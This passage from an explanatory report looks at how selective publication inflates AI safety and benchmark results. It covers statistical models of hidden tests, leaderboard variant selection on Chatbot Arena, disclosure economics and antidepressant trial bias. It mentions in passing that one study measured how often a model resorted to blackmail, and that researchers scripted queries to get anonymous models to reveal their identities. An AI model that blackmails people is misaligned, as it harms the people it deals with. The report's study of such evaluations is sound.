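The unreported tests can matter far more than the reported one. If the developer disclosed that exactly one of the five tests was positive, the probability that the method works would fall to about 0.5%, because a working method would very rarely fail four tests out of five.

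All of this assumes that the tests are independent, and a developer's tests often won't be. They may share attack prompts or a faulty grading program. If the five results always agree, they provide no more information than one result, and the figure goes back up to 67%. If the results always agree for half of the methods and are independent for the other half, it is 47%. Correlation therefore makes hidden failures less of a problem, but it also makes repeated successes weaker evidence. Five independent positives would make it almost certain that the method works, while five positives from tests that always agree would justify only 67% confidence.

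The other inputs matter too. If useless methods passed a test only 1% of the time, a success from a single test would justify 95% confidence that the method works, and a success selected from five tests would still justify 84%. So hidden tests do little harm when a method's effect is so large that chance could hardly produce it. Replying to Ioannidis, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that more published claims are false than many people suspect, but objected that his model greatly understates how much evidence a study can provide, which makes his argument partly circular. The 38% figure likewise follows from the chosen inputs and is not an estimate for AI safety research.

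The error grows as reports accumulate. If two developers each announce a success with the same method, an outsider who takes both at face value will be 94% confident that it works. If each developer ran five tests, the right figure is 60%. In *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016) modeled a scientific community that updates its confidence in a claim with each published result. Unless researchers published enough of their negative results, the community often came to accept false claims as fact. It could tell true claims from false ones more easily if negative results became easier to publish as a claim neared acceptance.

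AI systems that do research learn from the same skewed literature. Chauhan estimates in *Dead Science Walking* that a typical one could make the skew about 2.18 times as large, though the estimate is rough.

### Inflated effects

Most results are a matter of degree. Suppose a developer estimates how much a safeguard lowers the success rate of attacks, and the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is 2 percentage points. The developer publishes the estimate only if it is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero, which here means a reduction of more than 3.3 points. This is a common threshold, and a useless method passes it 5% of the time.

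If the safeguard does nothing, 95% of such tests go unpublished. The published 5% all show reductions of more than 3.3 points and average 4.1 points, or 2.06 standard errors. If the safeguard lowers the success rate by 2 points, or one standard error, the published estimates average 4.5 points (2.25 standard errors), more than twice the true effect.

These figures come from the truncated normal distribution, which is a bell curve with everything below the threshold cut off. If the true effect is θ standard errors and the threshold is c, then:

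average published estimate = θ + φ(c − θ) / [1 − Φ(c − θ)]

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the share of its area to the left of that point. For a useless method, θ is 0. The curve's height at 1.645 is 0.103 and the area to the right is 0.05, so the average published estimate is 0.103/0.05, or 2.06. For a true effect of 1, the height at 0.645 is 0.324 and the area to the right is 0.26. Their ratio is 1.25, and adding the true effect gives an average published estimate of 2.25.

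| True effect (standard errors) | Share of tests published | Average published estimate (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.06 |
| 1 | 26% | 2.25 |
| 2 | 64% | 2.59 |
| 3 | 91% | 3.17 |

A useless method and one with a true effect of 1 look almost the same in published results. They differ mainly in how often they pass the threshold. The useless method passes 5% of the time and the other passes 26% of the time, but an outsider can't calculate these rates without knowing how many tests were run.

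The problem is worst for tests with low power, meaning a small chance of detecting a real effect. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that when only large effects in either direction are selected, lower power leads to greater exaggeration relative to the true effect. At 13% power, published effects are about 2.9 times too large on average, according to *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020).

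Error bars don't solve this, because when power is below 50%, a 95% confidence interval around a published result contains the true value less than 95% of the time, as van Zwet and Cator also proved. Larger tests help. With four times as many attack prompts, the standard error in the example would halve to 1 point, and published estimates of a true 2-point reduction would average 2.6 points instead of 4.5.

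Readers can also correct the estimate by shrinking it toward zero. If the true effects of similar methods are centered on zero and typically about one standard error in size, van Zwet and Cator's formula cuts every estimate in half. But readers need to know how well similar methods usually work to choose the right amount of shrinkage, and selective disclosure hides this information. In medicine, researchers have measured the inflation directly for antidepressant trials, because a regulator also held the unpublished results.

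### The best of many variants

A developer can get an inflated result without discarding any method as a failure. Suppose it builds 20 versions of a safeguard, each of which actually lets through 10% of attacks, and tests each version on a different set of 500 attacks. The standard error of each score is about 1.3 percentage points. On average, the best of the 20 scores will be 1.87 standard errors below the true rate, so the developer will report that about 7.5% of attacks get through. When it tests the winning version on new attacks, around 10% will get through. The gap between the best score and the true rate grows slowly with the number of versions, from 1.54 standard errors for 10 versions to 2.51 for 100.

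Some versions really are better than others, and picking the best one is good engineering. The differences Anthropic reported between variants of its training datasets may well be real. A developer can separate real improvement from luck by choosing the winner on one set of questions and scoring it on another. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate method for developers who search for the best prompt. The developer splits the questions many times, uses one part of each split to weight the candidate prompts and the other to score them, and averages the results. In the paper's experiments, reporting the winner's original score instead could change the conclusion about whether the search had helped at all.

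The same inflation occurs even when every score is public. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that it ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points for the top-ranked models on 14 AI benchmarks (standard tests). On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the two leading models had solved 79.2%, which the paper adjusted to 78.3%. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this 0.9-point adjustment.

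The best-documented case of AI developers choosing among private scores is Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores and ranks the models on a public leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million of these contests. These are capability scores, which reflect how much users like a model's answers, not how safe the model is.

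Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues also used a script to ask the site's anonymous models for their identities. The answers identified 27 unreleased models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta then made one model public, which ranked second on the leaderboard, according to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The site didn't require companies to publish the scores of the variants they dropped.

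Singh and colleagues couldn't see those private scores either, so they estimated the benefit in other ways. In a simulation, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points higher than a single submission. The paper's summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, which doesn't match. They also entered two identical copies of a model made by Cohere, a competitor on the leaderboard that employed most of them. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

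The site's operator, Arena, disputed much of this. It said the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap between them was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise. Arena also said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit several variants. It estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would add only about 11 points, and that the advantage would fade as new users voted on the released model.

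In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, the operator added that the simulation did not distinguish between picking a variant that is better and picking one that scored higher by chance. The operator argued that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

Singh and colleagues give an example that helps separate real quality from luck in a winning score. It has 50 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and voting adds a standard error of about 6 points. Their approximate formula puts the winner 56 points above the average variant, but an exact calculation gives about 47, of which about 43 come from the winner being better and about 4 from luck. The operator is therefore right that luck explains little of the gain when variants differ this much. Readers can still be misled, because they are comparing one company's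 best of 27 with another company's only entry. The score is also of little use if the company releases a different version from the one users voted on, and Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the two matched.

Arena still lets companies test several variants privately. Under its policy as of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), it shares the results privately with the company. If the company then releases the model, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. The new votes correct for a score that was high by luck, but outsiders still don't learn how the other variants did.

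The case shows that large developers will test many variants in private when a platform lets them, and that the public may never learn about the variants that scored poorly. It is not evidence that developers do the same with safety tests, but this kind of selection would bias safety scores in the same way.

Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so testing 27 variants gives a company fewer than 27 independent chances at a lucky high score. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 such variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. On another leaderboard, they checked 394 pairs of adjacently ranked models from different providers. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be statistically significant even if no provider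 had hidden any results.

### Looking for selection in published results

Statisticians have developed several ways to detect selection from published results alone, mostly for medicine and psychology. In a funnel plot, each study is a dot whose horizontal position shows the estimated effect and whose height shows the estimate's precision. Large studies cluster near the true effect at the top, and small ones scatter widely at the bottom, so the dots form an upside-down funnel. If researchers have withheld small studies with disappointing results, one of the bottom corners will be missing. A lopsided funnel can also have other causes. For example, a safety method may really work better on the small models that teams with small budgets can afford to study.

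A p-curve uses p-values instead. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if the method had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If researchers tested useless methods and published only the significant results, the published p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, with a fifth below 0.01. If the methods worked and each study had an 80% chance of getting a significant result, about three-quarters of the significant p-values would be below 0.01. A p-curve can therefore suggest whether a set of successes reflects a real effect, but not how many failures went unpublished.

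Statisticians use selection models to estimate what is missing. They assume that a study's chance of publication depends on its p-value in some simple way, then look for the publication rates and true effects that best fit the published results. Among the academic survey experiments that Franco and colleagues traced, researchers had obtained about five null results for each one published, but fewer than two strong results for each one published. Franco and colleagues could calculate this from an archive, but statisticians using a selection model have to infer publication rates from the published studies alone. They therefore need many studies, including some with unfavorable results, and their estimates depend on how they assume publication is related to p-values.

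With enough data, the gap can be obvious. Van Zwet and Cator plotted more than a million results from medical papers, each divided by its standard error, and found a striking shortage of values between −2 and 2, roughly the range where results are not statistically significant.

Published tests of AI safety methods rarely meet the conditions for any of these tools, partly because there are too few studies of any one method. The usual advice in medicine is not to test a funnel plot for lopsidedness with fewer than ten studies, as *The SNP rs931794 in 15q25.1 Is Associated with Lung Cancer Risk* notes about its own lopsided plot of five. Even ten may be too few. In simulations reported in *Quantifying the risk of error when interpreting funnel plots*, all three tests examined had low power with ten trials. The widely used Egger's test detected publication bias at least half the time only when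 the bias was extreme or there were many studies, for example more than 50. Finding no sign of bias in the handful of published studies on training documents, for instance, would therefore be very weak evidence that there is none.

Developers also often report a percentage without the standard error needed to place a study on a funnel plot or calculate a p-value. A reader who knows how many prompts the developer used can estimate the error that comes from the choice of prompts. But results also vary when a developer retrains the same model with different random settings, and a reader can't estimate that variation from a single run. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a pilot check of ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended, only one of which met the standard for complete reporting. One person scored all the papers, and with so few of them the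 true share could be anywhere from 2% to 40%.

The lack of a common measure may be the hardest problem to fix. Anthropic measured how often a model resorted to blackmail, Google DeepMind measured how many attacks its probes missed, and OpenAI averaged scores across several tasks. These results can't sensibly be put on one scale, and more studies alone wouldn't solve this. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026) reviews more than 2,000 reports on ways to save computation in AI systems, but it could only count how many found an improvement. It couldn't include a funnel plot, which requires effect sizes, so it checked whether papers at named journals and conferences claimed improvements more often than preprints did. That comparison would miss any failure that researchers never wrote up.

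Counting successes is the crudest check for selection, but it can be useful. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review of 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids. The new method beat the standard one in 93% of them, though 79% of those claims relied on a weak version of the standard method. If the tests had 80% power, as in the earlier example, no more than 80% should be positive even if every method worked, so a higher share suggests selection or a flattering comparison. Outsiders seldom know the power, but the same paper also cites a psychology comparison that doesn't require it. In ordinary papers, 96% of the main results were positive, compared with 44% in papers that journals had agreed to publish whatever the outcome. AI safety has no similar set of papers large enough for such a comparison.

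Readers can also estimate how many hidden tests a developer could have run before its result stopped being convincing. In the example at the start of this section, an outsider should stop thinking that the method probably works if the developer may have run three or more tests. Yang and Chen do a similar calculation for leaderboards. Using their simpler method and main assumptions, they find that the top model's lead on one leaderboard would remain statistically significant if its makers had secretly tried about 13 variants, and possibly 17, but not 27. The calculation requires question-by-question results for both models and a guess about how similar the hidden variants were. It can't show how many variants a developer actually tried, but readers can use it to decide what number to ask about.

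## What outsiders can infer from silence

Readers can judge a method partly by what its developer doesn't publish. A regulator who knows that companies like to publish successes could assume the worst about any result a company doesn't show. If everyone did this, a company would gain nothing by hiding a bad result, and the bias toward publishing favorable results might disappear without new rules. Economists worked out this argument around 1980 for sellers who know more about a product than their customers do. Much of the later work is about why companies still keep quiet.

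### The unraveling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with closed boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, the seller knows how many are inside, and the buyer knows that the seller knows. The seller can be vague or say nothing, but can't lie. If the seller promises "at least six apples", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty.

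Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, works through an example with student grades spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only students with at least 3.8 reveal their grades. The silent students then average 2.9, so employers treat each of them as a 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would now do better by revealing, and once they do, the average among silent students falls to 2.45. Those between 2.45 and 2.9 reveal next, which lowers the average to about 2.23, and so on until only a student with exactly 2.0 has no reason to reveal. Economists call this process unraveling, and it would work the same way for developers whose safeguards block different shares of attacks.

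Grossman showed that the argument works even for a monopolist whose customers have never dealt with it before and never will again, as long as they understand what it stands to gain. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best strategy is to reveal everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

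The argument depends on five assumptions:

1. Readers know that the sender has the evidence.
2. Revealing it costs the sender almost nothing.
3. Readers can check what the sender reveals, so lying doesn't pay.
4. Readers assume the worst about whatever is missing.
5. The sender always wants readers to think that quality is high.

The unraveling stops partway if publishing has a drawback for the developer. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and publishing a result hurts the developer as much as a 0.1 drop in perceived quality. If developers hide everything below some threshold T, the hidden results average T/2. A developer at the threshold gets T − 0.1 by publishing and T/2 by staying silent, and these are equal when T is 0.2. Results below 0.2 therefore stay hidden, but readers who understand the situation know roughly how bad they are.

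Milgrom acknowledged that the first assumption is extreme, because it amounts to letting the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested studying a salesman whose number of data items is random and impossible to verify, but didn't pursue the idea.

### When readers don't know whether there is a result

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without helping competitors. In his model, a manager may not have the information and be unable to prove it, so investors who hear nothing can't tell whether the manager is uninformed or hiding bad news.

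Here is how this would work for AI developers. Suppose again that the quality of their safety methods is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each developer has a test result with probability p, and the result reveals the method's true quality. A developer with a result publishes it if it is above some threshold t. The silent developers are then a mixture. A share 1 − p of all developers have no result, and their methods average 0.5. Another share, p × t, are hiding a result, and their methods average t/2. So:

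average quality behind silence = [(1 − p) × 0.5 + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

At the threshold, publishing and staying silent must be equally attractive, so this average must equal t. Solving for t gives:

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

If half of developers have a result, t is 0.41, and if 90% have one, it is 0.24.

| Chance that a developer has a result (p) | Results that stay hidden | Share of silent developers who are hiding a result |
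|---|---|---|
| 10% | below 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | below 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | below 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | below 0.09 | 90% |

The steps that unravel the grades example have little effect here. If readers start by treating a silent developer's method as average, or 0.5, developers hide every result below 0.5. With p at 50%, silent developers' methods then average 0.417, and one more round lowers this to 0.414, where it stays. Developers with no result keep the average up because their methods are, on average, as good as anyone's, so a developer whose method scored 0.05 can stay silent and have readers treat it as a 0.41.

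Readers who reason this way aren't too optimistic on average, because they already allow for hidden results. But they overrate the bad methods and underrate the untested ones, which are worth 0.5. A reader who assumed the worst about every silent developer would be wrong about most of them when p is 50%, because 71% of silent developers have no bad results to hide.

The calculation assumes that whether a developer has a result is unrelated to how good its method is. If developers avoid testing methods they expect to fail, the untested methods will also be worse than average, and readers should rate a silent developer's method lower than these figures imply.

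A hidden result may come out later. Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, points out that managers reveal they were withholding information if they respond to bad news from elsewhere by releasing information showing that things aren't as bad as investors feared. In the example with p at 50%, a developer would hide a result of 0.3. If an outside test then lowered readers' estimate of the method to 0.2, the developer would want to publish its own result, and the date on that result would show how long the developer had withheld it.

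### Whether readers are skeptical enough

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the fourth assumption in the laboratory. One player saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a second player or say nothing. The second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more if the guess was high, and the second earned more if it was accurate. The first player couldn't lie and paid nothing to show the number, and both players knew that the first player had seen it. In theory, a first player with a 2 or higher should have shown it, and the second player should have taken silence to mean 1.

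Players instead showed high numbers and hid low ones. Jin and colleagues also asked players what they believed about each other. Those who hid their numbers predicted guessers' responses accurately on average, so hiding wasn't simply a mistake. Many guessers weren't skeptical enough of silence, and their stated beliefs were consistent with their guesses. For example, if players hide only 1s and 2s, hidden numbers average 1.5. But if guessers respond to silence with 2.5, a player with a 2 does better by hiding it.

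The guessers lacked skepticism when they weren't told, round after round, what the hidden numbers had been. Readers of safety research are usually in that position. Outsiders who are too trusting of a company's silence seldom learn what it was hiding, so they have little opportunity to become more skeptical. But a regulator's expert staff may be warier than people playing a short game for small sums.

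*Persuasion Bias in Science* describes a related experiment in which a researcher could use private information to choose a favorable sample and win an evaluator's approval. The researchers behaved much as theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly. Researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

In the example with developers, too little skepticism misleads readers most when nearly all developers have results. If readers assume a silent developer's method is average, developers hide every result below 0.5. When half of developers have a result, silent developers' methods actually average 0.42, so readers overrate them by 0.08. When 90% have one, the average falls to 0.30 and the error grows to 0.20.

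### Researchers who choose how many tests to run

So far, a developer has either one result or none. A real developer can keep testing, and outsiders don't know when it stopped.

*Strategic private experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) studies someone who gathers evidence privately, one piece at a time, and can hide the unfavorable pieces. This person can still persuade a skeptical decision maker by showing enough favorable results, provided each is informative enough. The earlier example helps explain why. If 80% of working methods and 10% of useless ones pass each test, a developer with a working method needs about six independent tests on average to collect five passes, while a developer with a useless method needs 50. Five passes are therefore good evidence when tests are expensive, because few developers would pay for 50 tests to promote something useless, but they prove very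 little when an automated test costs a few dollars.

Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results: The Cost of Proving Your Honesty*, modeled a biased researcher who decides how much research to do when readers can't see the amount. Readers expect a certain number of results and assume that any missing ones are bad. The researcher therefore does more research than if readers could see the amount, and discloses all of it. This leaves the researcher worse off, but society may gain from the extra research, so a law requiring researchers to disclose their results can do harm by removing the reason for the extra work. Henry also found cases in which the researcher withholds evidence, which makes such a law more attractive.

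*Bayesian Persuasion with Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Loerke, 2017) studies a sender who can also design each experiment. In the equilibria it focuses on, the sender persuades the reader less often when testing in private than when testing in public, but the reader gets better information. Like Henry's result, this is surprising, and it depends on readers who understand the sender's incentives and hold out for stronger evidence.

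However, readers may not know how much testing a sender can do. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who runs one public experiment and may then run more in private, up to a limit only the sender knows. One of the paper's examples fits a developer selling a safeguard. Suppose a customer buys nothing if the chance that the safeguard works is below one third, signs a small contract if it is between one third and two thirds, and signs a large one if it is higher. After a public test, the customer puts the chance at one half. The developer could now run a decisive private test and publish it only if the safeguard worked. A trusting customer would sign the large contract after good news and still sign the small one after silence. A customer who suspects this strategy will be less confident in the safeguard after silence, even if the developer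 never ran a second test.

If the public test had left the customer's confidence at three quarters, the developer would already have the large contract and nothing to gain from selective disclosure. If the customer knows that the developer could run at most, say, three more tests, the developer can prove it is hiding nothing by running all three and publishing the results, even if the tests are uninformative. Private testing damages the developer's credibility only when the customer doesn't know the limit, because then no number of published results can prove that there aren't others.

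Readers also have limited time. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's data, and the salesman reports the most favorable items. The buyer should then assume that every unreported item is no better than the worst reported one, but this works only if the buyer knows how many items there are. If 20 test scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best three will average about 90, and a reader who thinks the developer ran only three tests will not realize that the average of all 20 is 50.

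### How far the assumptions fit AI developers

Outsiders can sometimes be almost certain that a developer has a result. For example, Google has put probes into Gemini, so it very probably measures how many attacks the probes miss. If a company doesn't report such a measurement, the case falls near the bottom of the table, where silence is bad news unless publishing has some cost. Smith also argues that when managers clearly have the information, the cost of disclosure is a more likely explanation for their silence than Dye's.

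Experimental methods are closer to the top of the table. Before OpenAI published its results on training documents, few outsiders could have known whether it had tried the idea at a realistic scale, and outsiders can't tell which other developers have tried it since. If only one developer in ten has tested a method, outsiders can infer almost nothing about any particular company from its silence, and nearly half of all results can stay hidden. Outsiders are least able to correct the bias by being skeptical in these cases.

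The second assumption, that publishing is almost no burden, is often false for AI developers. Publishing failures tends to be a greater burden than publishing successes, so developers withhold more bad results than they would in the example above, where the burden is the same for both.

Outsiders often can't check a result because they lack the developer's model and data. Grossman's solution for quality that buyers can't verify is a warranty. A car buyer can't easily judge how well a car is built but can see whether it breaks down, so a seller who offers less than a full warranty makes buyers suspect that the car is bad. A developer could similarly promise to compensate customers when a safeguard fails. That might work for leaked business secrets, but customers may never notice some failures, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

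The fifth assumption is doubtful for AI developers too. A company that wants attention or regulation may withhold reassuring tests, and a reader who assumes the withheld tests were bad would be even more wrong than one who took the published tests at face value. Companies also have reason to hide their best methods from competitors. Smith cites a model in which good news prompts someone else to act against the firm, for example by entering its market, and in some equilibria the firm reveals only moderate results. If safety hoarding works this way, silence may mean that a method failed or that it worked unusually well.

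Real companies also reveal more bad news than these models predict, according to a study of voluntary earnings forecasts that Smith cites. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for candor or may fear lawsuits if they stay quiet. Both motives could apply to AI developers, so their silence may be weaker evidence of bad results than the models imply.

A public list of the tests each developer had run, without any results, would remove the uncertainty in Dye's model about which developers have results. Medicine has such lists, called trial registries. In the example with p at 50%, readers would know which developers had no result and would value their methods at 0.5 instead of 0.41. They would also know every other silent developer was hiding a result, so the unraveling could start again. Where publishing was costly or dangerous, some results would stay hidden, but readers would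 know they existed and could ask about them.

The list might also lead developers to test less. In Henry's model, researchers whose effort is visible do less research, because they no longer need extra results to prove their honesty. A developer worried about an embarrassing entry might also skip a test.

A developer that compiles its own list of tests could leave out a quick pilot that went badly. Readers would then not know how many other tests there were, which is the problem Dai and colleagues describe. A count kept by whoever runs the test would be more reliable. Arena, for instance, can see how many private variants a company enters on its leaderboard, and could publish that number even if the company didn't release the scores.

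## How selective publication was measured in drug trials

To measure selective publication in medicine, researchers needed a record of both published and unpublished trials, kept by someone other than drug companies and journals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a drug, has such a record.

A drug company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in an application to sell a drug. It files a protocol that sets out in advance how the researchers will collect and analyze the data, and names the primary outcome, the measure that decides whether the trial succeeded. After the trial, the company must report the results according to the protocol and hand over the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians analyze themselves. The agency therefore has a complete list of these trials, whether or not they were published, and knows how success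 was defined in each one before anyone saw the results.

### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Turner, Matthews et al. (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's files with the medical journals. They collected the agency's reviews of 74 trials, with 12,564 adult participants, for 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. Colleagues who had made Freedom of Information Act requests supplied paper copies of the reviews for the eight older drugs. The rest were on the FDA's website.

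The team then looked for a journal article about each trial. They searched databases and reference lists, contacted the manufacturer by phone or email, and finally sent it a certified letter with a deadline. If they found no article, they counted the trial as unpublished. Few of the articles named a primary outcome, so the team used the first comparison of drug and placebo in the results section, since most readers would take that for the main finding.

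The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive and 24 negative. Turner and colleagues called the other 12 questionable because the FDA had found them neither positive nor clearly negative, for example when the primary outcome wasn't significant but several secondary ones were.

| FDA's judgment | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA's judgment | No article found |
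|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read all of these articles would have learned of 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. In the FDA's files, 51% of the trials were positive. Missing trials explain only about half of this gap, and the 11 misleading articles explain the rest. If those articles had matched the FDA's conclusions, 37 of the 51 published trials (73%) would have looked positive.

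Those 11 articles are examples of outcome switching, which means changing the main measure after the data are in. The planned primary outcome wasn't significant in any of the trials, yet each article highlighted a different, positive result as if it were the primary one, and readers couldn't have noticed without the protocol. Two articles still mentioned the planned outcome less prominently, and nine left it out.

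*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers the same 74 trials and 31 newer ones. Journals published 25 of the negative trials, and ten of these appeared positive because the articles omitted or switched outcomes. The articles on another five didn't do this, but their abstracts still concluded that the treatment worked.

Turner and colleagues also measured how much the journals exaggerated the drugs' benefits. They expressed each effect as the difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On this scale, 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. The average effect was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journal articles, an increase of 32%. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11% to 69%.

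The two causes contributed similar amounts to this exaggeration. By the FDA's figures, the published trials had an average effect of 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15. Leaving out the unpublished trials raised the average from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way the articles reported the published trials raised it further to 0.41. A rule that made companies publish every trial but let them choose the main outcome afterward would have removed only part of the bias.

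Each of the 12 drugs still beat placebo when the team combined all of that drug's trials. The benefit was real but smaller than the journal articles had made it appear, and that difference matters to a doctor weighing a modest improvement against side effects.

It seems unlikely that the missing trials went unpublished because they were of lower quality. They were nearly as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients compared with 153. Turner and colleagues also point out that well-funded, well-staffed companies ran them under international guidelines, and that a company owed its patients a public explanation if a trial had a serious flaw. The similar sizes would also have made the bias hard to detect with a funnel plot, which is used to look for missing small studies.

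The comparison doesn't show who was responsible for the bias. A company may never have written up a failed trial, or a journal may have rejected the article. So although the figures prove publication bias, the missing trials alone don't prove that the companies disclosed selectively. Journals are harder to blame for the 11 misleading articles, since authors normally decide which result to put first. The team also left out articles that covered several trials at once, so some of the trials they counted as unpublished had probably appeared in those articles.

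Reporting bias extends beyond antidepressants, though they may be a bad case. *Reporting bias in medical research* lists examples from 40 medical conditions and about 50 treatments. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues updated the 2008 paper in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022). They note that similar comparisons for schizophrenia and anxiety drugs also showed bias, but less of it.

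### Does it matter who pays for a trial?

The antidepressant trials all came from drug companies, so they can't show whether companies report more favorably than other researchers do. Lundh and colleagues examined that question in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. They gathered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

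Company-sponsored studies reported favorable efficacy results 27% more often than other studies, and their overall conclusions favored the product 34% more often. Their conclusions also matched their results less often. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate quality for efficacy results and low quality for conclusions. Only four papers compared results on harms, too few to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

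The review found that company-sponsored studies did about as well as others on the standard checks, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments properly and followed them to the end. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who is getting which treatment. Selective reporting of outcomes was no more common in company-sponsored studies. Sloppier research therefore did not explain the bias, and a careful reader who checked only the methods would have missed it.

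Lundh and colleagues conclude that industry sponsorship biases studies in ways that the standard checks don't detect. Part of the difference may also have a more innocent explanation. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, suggest that companies may run trials designed to show that a treatment works, while a public funder pays for trials when experts are unsure. Companies would then get more favorable results even if they published everything. The Cochrane figures can't separate this from concealment, because the review had no complete list of the trials each sponsor had run.

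### Paroxetine and Study 329

Study 329 is a well-documented example of a failed trial that was reported as a success in the medical literature. SmithKline Beecham, which became GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) in 2000, ran it at 12 psychiatry centers in North America between 1994 and 1998. Researchers randomly assigned 275 adolescents with major depression to eight weeks of paroxetine (sold as Paxil), the older antidepressant imipramine, or placebo.

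The protocol had two primary outcomes. One was the change in a patient's score on the Hamilton scale, a standard measure of depression. The other was the share of patients who responded, meaning their score dropped by at least half or ended at 8 or below. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) later reanalyzed the company's data in *Restoring Study 329*. They calculated that the average score fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. These differences were not statistically significant, and neither drug did significantly better than placebo on any other primary or secondary outcome in the protocol.

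Before Study 329 was published, an internal company memo advised presenting the trial's positive data at a conference in November 1998 and then preparing a full article. It also warned that admitting the trial had not demonstrated efficacy would be commercially unacceptable, because it would undermine paroxetine's profile. A GSK spokeswoman later said that the memo drew an inappropriate conclusion and didn't fit the facts. If the memo reflected company policy, it provides evidence that the antidepressant comparison lacks, linking the company's publication plans to the trial's results.

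The article, which had 22 authors, appeared in 2001 in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry* and called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective". But according to *Clinical Trials and Drug Promotion*, company documents that emerged in later lawsuits showed that the trial was negative on all eight efficacy outcomes in the protocol and positive for harm.

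*No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015) recounts that in 2002 an FDA officer who reviewed Study 329 wrote that it should count as "a failed trial". That verdict was correct, but it was in a government file, and doctors were reading the journal and the advertising. According to the New York attorney general's office, doctors in the United States prescribed the drug to children and adolescents more than two million times that year. All of these prescriptions were off-label, meaning for a use the FDA had not approved, and they followed a marketing campaign that credited the study with showing "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety".

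In 2004 the attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, the suit alleged that the company had suppressed and misreported trial data to make Paxil (paroxetine) falsely appear safe and effective for depressed children. GSK has since had to post the results of all its sponsored trials in an online register. *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (Sugarman, Loree and colleagues, 2014) used that register to analyze a complete set of the company's paroxetine trials.

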